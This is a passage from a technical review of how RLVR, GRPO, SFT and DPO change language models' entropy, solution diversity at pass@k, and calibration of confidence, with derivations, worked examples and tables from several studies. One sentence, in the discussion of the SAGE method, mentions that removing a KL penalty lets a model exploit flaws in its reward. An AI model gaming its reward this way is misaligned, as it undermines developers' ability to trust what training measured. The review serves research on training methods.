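A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Entropy therefore falls when an update raises the scores of tokens that were already probable. A plain policy-gradient update with learning rate $\eta$ changes each score by $\eta\,\pi(a)A(a)$, where $A(a)$ is the token's advantage. Substituting this gives

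$$\Delta H \approx -\eta\,\text{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \pi(a)A(a)\big)$$

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and only the more likely one leads to the right answer. The average reward is 0.8, so the advantages are +0.2 and −0.8, and the tokens' scores change by $+0.16\eta$ and $-0.16\eta$. The covariance between the tokens' log-probabilities and these changes is $0.071\eta$, so entropy falls by about that amount. If only the less likely token leads to the right answer, the signs flip and entropy rises by the same amount.

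On this account, entropy falls during RLVR because models are usually right when they are confident. When Cui and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, the covariance stayed positive throughout, and its curve closely resembled that of entropy loss. The covariance was smaller on hard problems, where the model's most probable answer is less reliably correct. A few tokens account for much of the effect. At the first training step, a per-token version of the covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%.

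The derivation assumes that each position has its own adjustable scores, but a real network shares parameters across positions and prompts. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that entropy also falls on prompt tokens, and falls faster when the prompts come from the training domain. RLVR assigns no reward to prompt tokens, so the updates evidently affect more than the rewarded text.

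### The relation between entropy and reward

Cui and colleagues trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, by default without a KL penalty. Entropy dropped sharply at the start and kept falling toward zero. Over 2,400 updates, the first 200 accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the gain in accuracy. Within each run, a curve with only two fitted numbers linked entropy to accuracy $R$ on held-out problems:

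$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

With invented values of $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, a model starting at an entropy of 1 has an accuracy of 16%. Its accuracy rises to 37% when entropy has halved, and to a maximum of $b - a$, or 50%, when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 steps of the Qwen2.5 runs and predicted the following 200 with an average error of about one percentage point. Three different reinforcement learning algorithms produced the same curve on Qwen2.5-7B, so $a$ and $b$ seem to depend on the model and the training data rather than the algorithm.

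Cui and colleagues describe this as the model trading entropy for reward. The curve alone can't establish that, because accuracy and entropy both change quickly at first and then level off, so a simple formula could connect them even if neither caused the other. Cui and colleagues note that studies using other models, or training on answers from other sources, saw different patterns. Models trained with their own remedies reached higher accuracy while keeping more than ten times as much entropy, so a model can become accurate without losing nearly all its entropy.

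Low token entropy doesn't by itself mean that a model can solve fewer problems, which is the claim that has caused the most argument.

### The pass@k dispute

Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions when training makes success rates more uneven across problems. Suppose a model solves each of ten problems 5% of the time. Its pass@1 is 5%, and its pass@64 is $1 - 0.95^{64}$, or 96%. If training raises the success rate to 50% on six problems and lowers it to 0.1% on the other four, pass@1 rises to 30%. The model is now almost certain to solve each of the six improved problems within 64 attempts, but it has only a 6% chance of solving each of the other four, so pass@64 drops to 62%.

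Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found that models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved more problems than their base models when given few attempts, but fewer when given many. The pattern held across mathematics, code and visual reasoning. For mathematics, they compared Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 8B with their RLVR versions, drawing up to 1,024 samples per problem. The base models caught up somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. The 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME competition, including all 19 that its RLVR version solved.

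With so many attempts, a model could reach some right answers by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest problems it solved, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained model. They conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions the base model could already reach and doesn't teach it new ones. The base model also gave high probability to the trained model's answers, which supports this conclusion, but they checked only two problems.

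Their tables also contain evidence that reinforcement learning doesn't always narrow the range of solutions. When a model was trained with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems, its pass@256 on held-out problems fell only from 69.1% to 68.3% in the first 150 steps, then to 63.9% by step 450. In a comparison of six algorithms, where GRPO's figures match those from step 150, three had a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on the held-out problems, and all six did on MATH500. The model also showed signs of overfitting between steps 150 and 450, when pass@1 rose from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems but only from 25.1% to 28.3% on the held-out ones. Long training on a small set of problems may therefore have contributed as much to the later drop in pass@256 as the objective did.

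*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found no consistent drop in pass@k after reinforcement learning. It tested only $k$ = 1, 5 and 10, where Yue and colleagues would also expect the trained model to outperform the base model, so the two papers don't really conflict.

Newer results at larger $k$ are mixed. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, measured pass@64 on six mathematics benchmarks and on Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines given numbers to reach a target.

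| Comparison | k | Pass@1 | Pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues: Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO for 450 steps, held-out problems | 256 | 10.2% → 28.3% | 69.1% → 63.9% |
| Zhou and Li: Qwen2.5-3B, PPO on Countdown, steps 50 to 275 | 64 | 5.1% → 28.5% | 50.0% → 37.6% |
| Zhou and Li: Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, GRPO on Countdown, steps 25 to 450 | 64 | 12.1% → 42.9% | 63.3% → 57.0% |
| Zhou and Li: Qwen2.5-7B, RLVR, six benchmarks | 64 | 37.9% → 51.0% | 75.4% → 76.0% |
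| Zhou and Li: Olmo 3 7B, from DPO to RLVR, six benchmarks | 64 | 50.8% → 61.3% | 78.4% → 82.8% |

The last row is the clearest case of RLVR raising both figures. RLVR there started from a model already trained with SFT and DPO, whereas the models in the fourth row went straight from pretraining to RLVR. The comparison doesn't include the Olmo 3 base model, which could still overtake the final model beyond 64 attempts.

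*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports that its method improves on the base model's pass@1 and pass@256 in the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families. The method finds problems at the edge of what the base model can solve, gives the model a teacher's guidance on them, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it learned. The new solutions may therefore come from the teacher. Yue and colleagues had already found that training on a stronger model's reasoning raises pass@k at every $k$ they tested, as they expected from a method that brings in outside knowledge.

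These results suggest that long RLVR runs can reduce the number of problems a model can solve given many attempts when they start from a base model, use a small set of problems and have no outside guidance. Shorter runs and runs that follow broad SFT often don't.

### Where solutions disappear

Pass@k counts solved problems, so it doesn't measure narrowing on problems the model still solves. Zhou and Li give an example from GSM8K about a baker who ends up with 110 cookies. One can work backward from the 110 or set up an equation for the unknown number. Of the Qwen2.5-7B base model's 59 correct answers, 10 worked backward. None of the 64 answers from its RLVR version did, and 53 set up the same kind of equation. Both models have a pass@64 of 100% on this problem.

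On Countdown, Zhou and Li could count solutions exactly. Given the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 are valid. A program listed every such solution for 150 problems and grouped them by opening, meaning the first number and operation. These two solutions share the opening "4 ×". The chance of solving a problem through opening $b$ is then a product:

$$P(\text{solve via } b) = P(\text{start with } b) \times P(\text{finish correctly} \mid \text{start with } b)$$

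The share of valid solutions that the PPO model found in 320 samples fell from 34% at step 50 to 11% at step 275. This is only partly because the model stopped solving some problems altogether. On the 58 problems that it solved at both points, the share fell from 56% to 29%.

These figures start from step 50 because the base model rarely produced output in a valid format. In 320 samples, it found only 10% of the solutions, slightly fewer than the final model. RLVR first widened the range of usable answers by teaching the format, then narrowed that range. Comparing only the base and final models would not have revealed either change.

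To find out which factor in the product had shrunk, Zhou and Li compared the probabilities of 1,530 valid solutions at an early and a late checkpoint. Up to the first operation, the average log-probability per token fell by 4.50, a 90-fold drop in probability. Over the rest of the solution, it fell by 0.28, a drop in probability of about a quarter. In a separate series of GRPO checkpoints, the corresponding drops in log-probability were 8.08 and 0.71.

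They then wrote the opening for the model, for instance "Let me try: 4 *", and let it continue. Late in training, the PPO model produced a valid solution with the chosen opening 1.8% of the time on its own and 21% of the time when the opening was supplied. At step 50, the rate with the opening supplied was 11%. Part of the jump from 1.8% to 21% is automatic, because the model no longer has to choose that opening. The increase from 11% to 21% compares the same supplied openings at two points in training, so it shows that the model became better at finishing these solutions even though it had become less likely to start them.

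The strictest test used 28 openings that had led to valid solutions at step 50 but never appeared in 320 samples at step 275. Given one of these openings, the step-275 model finished correctly 53% of the time and the step-50 model 48%, a difference well within the margin of error. The later model could clearly still use these openings, but RLVR had changed how often it chose them.

The result is probably weaker for longer problems. After the opening in Countdown, only 6 to 10 tokens of calculation remain, so the model has few chances to make a mistake. When Zhou and Li gave the RLVR model first calculations that the base model had used but the RLVR model had dropped, it reached the right answer 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH500. However, further tests on Countdown showed that the model finishes solutions less reliably as the remaining reasoning gets longer, which adds a second source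 of loss.

If reaching the missing solutions depends on how the answer begins, changing only the surface of the output should recover few of them. Asking the late PPO model for a different method raised the share of solutions found from 11.1% to 12.5%. Sampling at a temperature of 1.0 raised it to 12.7% but slightly lowered accuracy. Blending some of the model's later layers with their step-50 weights raised it to 15.2% without lowering accuracy. Drawing half the samples from the step-50 model raised it to 21.1%, but pass@1 fell from 27.8% to 16.1%.

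### SFT can do similar damage

Supervised fine-tuning can also raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B for ten passes through 30,000 mathematics examples. Pass@1 kept rising, but pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell as more of a model's samples for a problem followed the same sequence of operations.

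Dang and colleagues then trained several of these SFT checkpoints further with PPO. Pass@1 improved further, but pass@k at larger $k$ could still fall. In their theory, as in the earlier analyses, training on reward alone drifts toward one of several equally good answers, and a KL penalty only preserves their starting proportions. Neither would therefore restore an answer that SFT has made rare.

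Averaging the weights of the last SFT checkpoint with those of an early one almost fully restored pass@k and also improved pass@1. GRPO reached higher accuracy with less data when it started from the averaged model. Weight averaging worked after both SFT and RLVR, which suggests that both methods suppress solution routes without erasing them.

How much the range of solutions narrows depends on the data and the model. When Dang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 114,000 varied problems with reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, pass@16 and pass@32 on competition problems kept rising, but more slowly than before.

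Zhou and Li show that SFT can instead broaden the range of solutions a model finds. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on Countdown solutions listed by their program. With one example solution per problem, the model found 47% of the valid solutions on new problems, and with eight it found 77%. Their GRPO model found 27% late in training. They conclude that narrowing is specific to reinforcement learning on a model's own samples. But the SFT model saw answers from a complete solver, while the GRPO model had to discover its own, so the comparison changes both the objective and the information available. Matsutani and colleagues titled a 2025 paper *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*. SFT did expand the range of solutions in Zhou and Li's experiment, but not in the models that Dang and colleagues trained for ten epochs.

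Too much SFT may also leave a model that RLVR can't improve. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 5,000 programming problems and saved checkpoints after 1.0 to 5.8 epochs. They then trained each checkpoint with the same 400 steps of GRPO and averaged the results over three runs.

| SFT epochs | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO |
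|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% |

The checkpoint with the best pass@1 was the worst starting point for GRPO. Aphale and Liu attribute this to groups in which every answer is wrong, which give GRPO no learning signal. With eight answers per group and a success rate of $p$, the chance of an all-wrong group is $(1-p)^8$, which exceeds one half once $p$ drops below 8.3%. In one run, the 5.8-epoch model's pass@1 had fallen to 2.0% by step 200. At that rate, 85% of groups contain no right answer.

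This explains why a model that has fallen so low struggles to recover, but not why it fell. All the Qwen checkpoints started above the 8.3% threshold, and a group without a learning signal shouldn't lower accuracy. Aphale and Liu suggest that the optimiser's momentum and weight decay may be causes, but they didn't test them separately. The size of the effect is also uncertain. In another evaluation, with 128 samples per problem instead of 20, pass@10 after GRPO was 59.7% for the 1.0-epoch model and 55.3% for the 5.8-epoch model, a far smaller gap than in the table. In that evaluation, every Qwen checkpoint had a lower pass@10 after GRPO than before.

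A 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model showed no such reversal. Longer SFT lowered its entropy from 0.399 to 0.185, but its highest pass@10 during GRPO stayed between 86% and 89% at every SFT depth. Its pass@1 before GRPO was at least 35%, so most groups would have contained both right and wrong answers. Low entropy after SFT is therefore a warning sign mainly when the model also rarely solves the training problems.

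### What attempts to preserve entropy reveal about the cause

Lower entropy accounts for only part of the pass@k gap between the RLVR model and its base model. Yue and colleagues raised the RLVR model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched the base model's, and pass@k improved slightly but remained below the base model's. This agrees with the Countdown results, since the lost routes depend on a few early choices and a higher temperature adds randomness throughout the output.

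An entropy bonus adds the model's entropy to the training objective. Cui and colleagues found that its effect was very sensitive to the weight placed on it. Weights of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, and 0.01 made entropy explode. A weight of 0.005 kept entropy stable, but accuracy was no better than with other methods. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) instead adds a capped entropy term to each token's advantage. The rationale is that words that steer an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy, so a bonus on them should encourage exploration where it matters.

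An ordinary KL penalty toward the reference model did no better. In Cui and colleagues' runs, it stabilized entropy but lowered accuracy. In Yue and colleagues' test, adding a penalty with a weight of 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but greatly lowered pass@128. If the absence of a penalty had caused the loss of range, adding one should have raised pass@128. A KL penalty also failed to rescue Aphale and Liu's overtrained Qwen checkpoint.

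Asymmetric clipping, also called clip-higher, lets a single update raise a token's probability further. The usual limit is 20%, so a token at a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while a token at 0.9 can rise to 1. Clip-higher raises this limit to 28% and leaves the limit on decreases unchanged, which gives rare but successful tokens more room to rise. By the covariance formula, reinforcing such tokens raises entropy. In Cui and colleagues' experiments, clip-higher raised entropy early in training, but training later became unstable. Average accuracy across seven benchmarks rose from 45.8% to 47.2% for the 32B model but only from 38.6% to 38.8% for the 7B model.

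Clip-higher doesn't seem to keep pass@k from falling. Of the six algorithms Yue and colleagues compared, DAPO, which includes clip-higher, had the lowest pass@256 on held-out problems. DAPO also changes how training selects problems, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of clip-higher. Aphale and Liu used the same 28% limit in all their runs, and their overtrained model still collapsed.

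Cui and colleagues developed two methods that act directly on the tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov randomly leaves some of them out of the update, and KL-Cov penalizes the model for changing their probabilities. Each affects at most 0.2% of tokens. When entropy had leveled off under ordinary GRPO, it was still more than ten times higher under KL-Cov. With KL-Cov, average accuracy also rose from 38.6% to 40.6% for the 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for the 32B model. This is good causal evidence that a tiny share of tokens drives entropy collapse. It is weaker evidence about the range of solutions, because Cui and colleagues measured average accuracy, not pass@k or the number of distinct solutions.

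Other methods change the distribution that the penalty keeps the model close to. *SAGE* multiplies the reference model's probabilities by a guide function that can favor uncertain or rarely chosen tokens. It argues that removing the penalty lets the model exploit flaws in the reward, and that a forward KL penalty spreads probability over answers that earn no reward.

*Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a penalty to correct answers only. An ordinary KL penalty does three things at once: it holds the total probability of being right near its old value, preserves the mix of right answers and preserves the mix of wrong ones. The paper's method, CoKL, keeps only the second part:

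$$D_{\text{KL}}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}^{+} \,\|\, \pi_\theta^{+}\right)$$

where $\pi^{+}$ is the model's distribution over correct answers, rescaled to add up to one. A model can then move all its probability from wrong answers to right ones at no cost, provided the right answers keep their relative proportions. The best possible result is therefore the filtered model.

CoKL therefore targets the drift among equally good answers that the theory predicts when training has no penalty. The paper reports that CoKL balances learning a new task and keeping old abilities better than existing penalties do. But CoKL also stores correct answers from the reference model and trains on them directly, much as SFT would. When the current model gets every answer to a stored prompt wrong, only this SFT-like part of the penalty remains. Some of CoKL's benefit could therefore come from rehearsing stored answers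 rather than from limiting the drift. Separating the two would require comparing CoKL with GRPO plus SFT on the same stored answers.

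## Which objectives make a model's confidence unreliable?

A model that concentrates on a few answers also becomes more confident in them. This is harmless if the answers are right, but post-trained models are often nearly certain of wrong answers. How much the objective contributes to this overconfidence depends partly on which kind of confidence one measures.

### Three kinds of confidence

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. Token probability is the probability the model gives the word "Canberra", perhaps 0.7. Agreement among samples is the share of its answers that name Canberra, perhaps 35 of 50, whether in one word or a sentence. Stated confidence is how sure the model writes that it is, such as 95%. For longer answers, researchers often show the model its own answer, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability of "Yes", which is a variant of token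 probability.

Most users see only the text, so they can't use token probabilities to judge how reliable an answer is. Checking whether repeated samples agree stops helping after mode collapse, because the model then repeats wrong answers as consistently as right ones.

Most of these studies report both expected calibration error (ECE) and AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Halving every confidence would leave AUROC unchanged but could greatly raise ECE.

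Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed in 2022 that base models' token probabilities can be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Calibration plots in OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) showed that the model's confidence matched its accuracy clearly less well after RLHF than before. Developers have since mostly stopped publishing such plots. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, found no calibration results in nine recent model reports, so the newer evidence comes mainly from tests of open models.

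### Why imitation should calibrate a model

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why next-token pretraining could calibrate a model's confidence in the meaning of its answers. If a meaning shared by 70% of a model's samples were right only 60% of the time, multiplying the probability of every wording of that answer by 0.64, then rescaling, would lower its share to 60%. This would reduce the part of the loss that depends on meaning from 0.696 to 0.673. A model trained to minimise that loss should already have made such a simple improvement.

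In general, the adjustment is

$$\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x)\, e^{\tau(c)} \;\text{ if } y \text{ has the favored meaning, and } \;\tilde{p}(y \mid x) \propto p(y \mid x) \;\text{ otherwise}$$

where $c$ is the total probability of the favored meaning and $\tau$ is any function with values between −1 and 1. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that confidence in the favored meaning is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this form lowers the loss.

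The proof doesn't guarantee that real models reach this point. That step assumes that pretraining finds every improvement that is easy to learn, which has been only partly proved. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can estimate, before it writes its first token, how likely its answer is to have each meaning. This is plausible for a question about the capital of Australia, but much less so for a long calculation.

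The argument also applies to SFT, which uses the same loss, but it guarantees calibration only with respect to the training data. If a teacher model wrote the examples and always makes the same mistake on some question, the SFT model that best fits those examples will make that mistake with full confidence.

Nakkiran and colleagues derived three predictions: base models should be calibrated when they answer directly, reinforcement learning or preference training can break calibration, and writing out reasoning before answering can also break it. They tested these predictions in over 650 runs on two mathematics and two factual datasets, with models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They sampled 50 answers per question and used another model to group factual answers by meaning.

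Nearly all base models that answered directly were well calibrated, whatever their size. Many instruction-tuned models were not, and most of those were overconfident. In one Mistral-7B family, the base and SFT models were better calibrated than the version also trained with DPO, although the DPO stage also used new data.

Reasoning in writing made base models underconfident on mathematics. Their most common final answer to school problems was almost always right, but often only a weak plurality of samples gave it. If 30 of 50 samples agree and that answer is right 98% of the time, the model's confidence is 38 points too low. Post-trained models reason in writing more readily than base models, and some Qwen models did so even when asked for a single word. Unless a comparison controls for this, an effect of reasoning can look like an effect of training.

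To test the theory further, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-on networks to predict each Qwen2.5 model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. The models whose distributions were easiest to predict were also the best calibrated, as the theory requires.

### What rewards and preferences do

Maximising a pass/fail reward gives a model a reason to be overconfident whenever it is unsure. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right, but A is right for 70% of such questions and B for 30%. SFT on the right answers is best served by giving A a probability of 0.7. If the model gives A with probability $q$, its expected pass/fail reward is

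$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. Always choosing the likelier answer is the best way to be accurate, but it makes the answer's probability useless as a measure of confidence.

A KL penalty only moderates this, because A still has a higher average reward. If the reference model gives A a probability of 0.7 and the alternative 0.3, the tilted optimum raises A's probability to 0.78 at $\beta = 1$ and 0.99 at $\beta = 0.1$.

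In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) go further and argue that, without an entropy term, every optimum for a pass/fail reward puts all its probability on one answer. That claim is too strong, since any spread over right answers earns the same reward. Certainty about a right answer also isn't overconfidence. The harm comes when the model carries that certainty over to new questions and gets them wrong, as Ma and colleagues also note.

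DPO can make a model overconfident in a different way, because its loss on a pair keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected answers widens. The gap can also widen because the rejected answer becomes rarer, so *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) is wrong to conclude from the falling loss that the model's top token must approach certainty. Preference collapse, in which the answer a minority of labellers preferred nearly disappears, would also raise token confidence.

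A reward that depends only on the final answer is the same whether the model's stated confidence is 60% or 99%, so any change in stated confidence is a by-product of training. A trained reward model can affect stated confidence directly. According to Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, Leng and colleagues found that reward models tend to give higher scores to confident answers, whether or not they are right.

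### The same questions under three objectives

Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, ran the most direct comparison of objectives. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct with SFT, GRPO and DPO for 1,600 steps each, on the same examples from seven benchmarks. On multiple-choice and classification tasks, confidence was the chosen label's token probability divided by the total probability of all allowed labels. On mathematics and trivia, it was the probability of "Yes" when the model checked whether its own answer was correct. The training data included such checks of both right and wrong answers.

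| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT was clearly best on both measures. The paper's abstract claim that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable overstates the results. Both lowered calibration error, probably largely because accuracy rose, and GRPO left AUROC almost unchanged. DPO's AUROC fell, but only because of GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, where it dropped from 0.773 to 0.629. The average over the other six tasks stayed at 0.81. The DPO model got only about 6% of the GSM8K problems wrong, so that drop is based on few errors.

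The results for TriviaQA match the theory closely. Xie and colleagues sorted each model's answers into ten equal groups by confidence. In one group, the GRPO model's answers were right 44% of the time, and its average confidence was 0.01. In the next group up, its answers were right 67% of the time, and its average confidence was 0.96. In the corresponding groups for the SFT model, answers were right 44% and 64% of the time, with average confidences of 0.46 and 0.64.

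GRPO gave the self-check a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, so the best policy is to say "Yes" whenever the answer is more likely right than wrong. The jump near 50% matches that policy. SFT on the same checks instead trains the model to match how often the answers are actually correct.

The difference affects how useful the confidence is. In one test, the system looked up documents only when the model's confidence fell below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the starting model's lookup rate only from 25% to 31%, because most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. The SFT model's rate rose from 2% to 84%, and at one setting it got 95% of the possible gain in accuracy by looking up documents for 58% of the questions.

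The comparison has three limitations. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning, and Xie and colleagues didn't test its base model, so the results show that SFT can repair calibration but not that reinforcement learning had damaged it. They also tested on the same seven tasks they trained on, which favors a method that learns the frequencies in its data. Finally, the DPO pairs were artificial, with random wrong labels or, for mathematics and trivia questions, empty strings as the rejected answers. Ordinary preference data could have a different effect.

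### Base models and their post-trained versions

Studies of released models measure the effect of the whole post-training process. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six base models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families with their instruction-tuned versions on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. The average ECE of the token probabilities was 0.06 for the base models, 0.19 for the instruction-tuned models with the same plain prompt, and 0.22 for the instruction-tuned models with their chat template. Most of the increase therefore came from post-training's changes to the weights rather than from the chat template.

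The size of the effect varied widely. Without the template, post-training raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 70B only from 0.057 to 0.080, but it raised that of Gemma 3 4B from 0.062 to 0.384. All these models had some form of post-training, so whether a model has been post-trained is, by itself, a poor predictor of how badly calibrated it will be.

The percentages the models stated were poorly calibrated even in the base models, with an average ECE of 0.39, and this rose to 0.61 in the instruction-tuned models with their templates. These figures are high partly because the researchers asked about all four options for each question, including the three wrong ones. Still, calibrated token probabilities evidently don't guarantee calibrated stated percentages.

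Instruction-tuned models also expressed more confidence in an answer when it appeared as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer in either the assistant's turn or the user's. When it was in the assistant's turn, the models' stated percentage was 18 points higher on average, and the probability they assigned to it being true was 16 points higher. Moving the answer to the user's turn lowered the ECE of stated percentages by 0.18 without retraining. A tendency to agree with users would instead have raised confidence in answers from the user's turn. The experiment doesn't show which stage created this bias, because it compares only the start and the end of post-training.

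Huang and colleagues tested five pairs of models on 22,267 factual questions. Their measure is the average token probability of the answer (a geometric mean), and they count an error as confident if that average is at least 0.95. Base models made between 38 and 104 confident errors, and their post-trained versions made 10 to 35 times as many. They also followed the Tülu 3 checkpoints:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
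|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.5% | 0.3% (63) | 4% |
| SFT | 13.3% | 1.2% (258) | 8% |
| DPO | 21.3% | 2.8% (621) | 12% |
| RLVR | 24.6% | 3.8% (852) | 13% |

The count of confident errors rose about 14-fold, but much of the increase came from the later models being confident far more often. The last column, calculated from the other two, rose about threefold. SFT roughly doubled it, so it doesn't always preserve calibration. This fits the theory, since Tülu 3's SFT data cover a wide mix of tasks and don't represent obscure factual questions. DPO added the most confident errors, and RLVR added a smaller number.

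Answer length can distort this measure, although length hardly changed across the Tülu 3 stages. In the older Zephyr family, the base model made 186 confident errors, the SFT model made 13, and the DPO model made 655. The low SFT count doesn't show good calibration, because that model answered in full sentences, whose ordinary words lower the average confidence.

Huang and colleagues' test doesn't support their conclusion, which Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues share, that most of the rise in confident errors comes from the trained weights. Llama 3 8B made 637 confident errors with its chat template, 108 without it and 18 as a base model. The template therefore accounts for about 85% of the increase in Llama 3 8B, 66% in Qwen3-8B and 49% in Mistral-7B. The prompts without a template also lacked the example questions that the base models received, so the rest of the increase may not come entirely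 from the weights.

Some of the paper's figures contradict one another. In the main comparison, post-training lowers Mistral-7B's accuracy from 52% to 42%, but in the breakdown by benchmark, it raises accuracy on both benchmarks. The paper reports 38 confident errors for the Llama 3.1 base model in one place and 63 in another. Confident errors increase after post-training in every version of the figures, but the exact multiples are unreliable.

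In the same paper, Huang and colleagues ran a more controlled experiment, training one Mistral-7B checkpoint on the same preference pairs for ten passes. Under standard DPO, ECE rose from 0.282 after the first pass to 0.410 after the tenth, and accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. They then changed the loss so that a pair had no further effect once its gap passed a limit, which was lower where the reference model was uncertain. ECE still rose, from 0.279 to 0.363, but accuracy held steady. The unlimited gap therefore contributes to overconfidence, but limiting it removed only about a third of the increase in ECE.

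In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a temperature fitted to one kind of question often fails on another. This implies that post-training does not make every probability too sharp by the same amount, so a single higher temperature would not repair calibration. They propose further fine-tuning that rewards less concentrated predictions.

### What RLVR adds

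Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems and measured its token-based and stated confidence before and after that training. They report ECE and positive calibration error (PCE), which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. The figures are averages over five mathematics benchmarks.

| | Accuracy | ECE | PCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-based, before GRPO | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
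| Token-based, after GRPO | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Stated, before GRPO | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Stated, after GRPO | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

They conclude that RLVR makes overconfidence worse. For token-based confidence, PCE rose, and average confidence on one competition benchmark climbed from about 0.88 to above 0.98, but ECE fell because the model answered correctly more often. For stated confidence, both PCE and ECE fell.

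The PCE figures are also hard to interpret. The paper defines PCE as the sum of only some of the terms in ECE, so PCE can't be larger than ECE, yet after GRPO the reported PCE is 0.362 and the ECE is 0.248. The reported PCE may be an average over the overconfident bins alone, in which case it could rise even if fewer answers fell into those bins.

The clearest evidence of harm is that AUROC fell for both kinds of confidence. After GRPO, the stated percentages were barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained, so this is the effect of additional RLVR.

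### Which comparisons isolate an objective?

| Study | Kind of confidence | What differs between the models |
|---|---|---|
| Nakkiran and colleagues, Mistral family | Agreement among samples | Each stage's objective and data |
| Xie and colleagues | Token probability, including self-checks | Mainly the objective |
| Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues | Token probability and stated confidence | All of post-training, with the template tested separately |
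| Huang and colleagues, released models | Token probability | Post-training and often the prompt |
| Huang and colleagues, ten passes of DPO | Token probability | A limit in the loss |
| Ma and colleagues | Token-based and stated confidence | Additional RLVR and its data |

Only Xie and colleagues' comparison and Huang and colleagues' ten-pass experiment change the objective while keeping the starting checkpoint and nearly all the data fixed. Ma and colleagues did not train a copy with SFT on the same problems, so some of their effect could come from further training on mathematics. Finding out which objective first damages calibration would require training a base model separately with several objectives, and none of the comparisons in the table does this.

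### Rewarding accurate confidence

If reinforcement learning as such caused overconfidence, changing the reward wouldn't help. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this by rewarding the model for accurate stated confidence. Their reward uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. With $R$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ the stated probability, it has the form

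$$R - (q - R)^2$$

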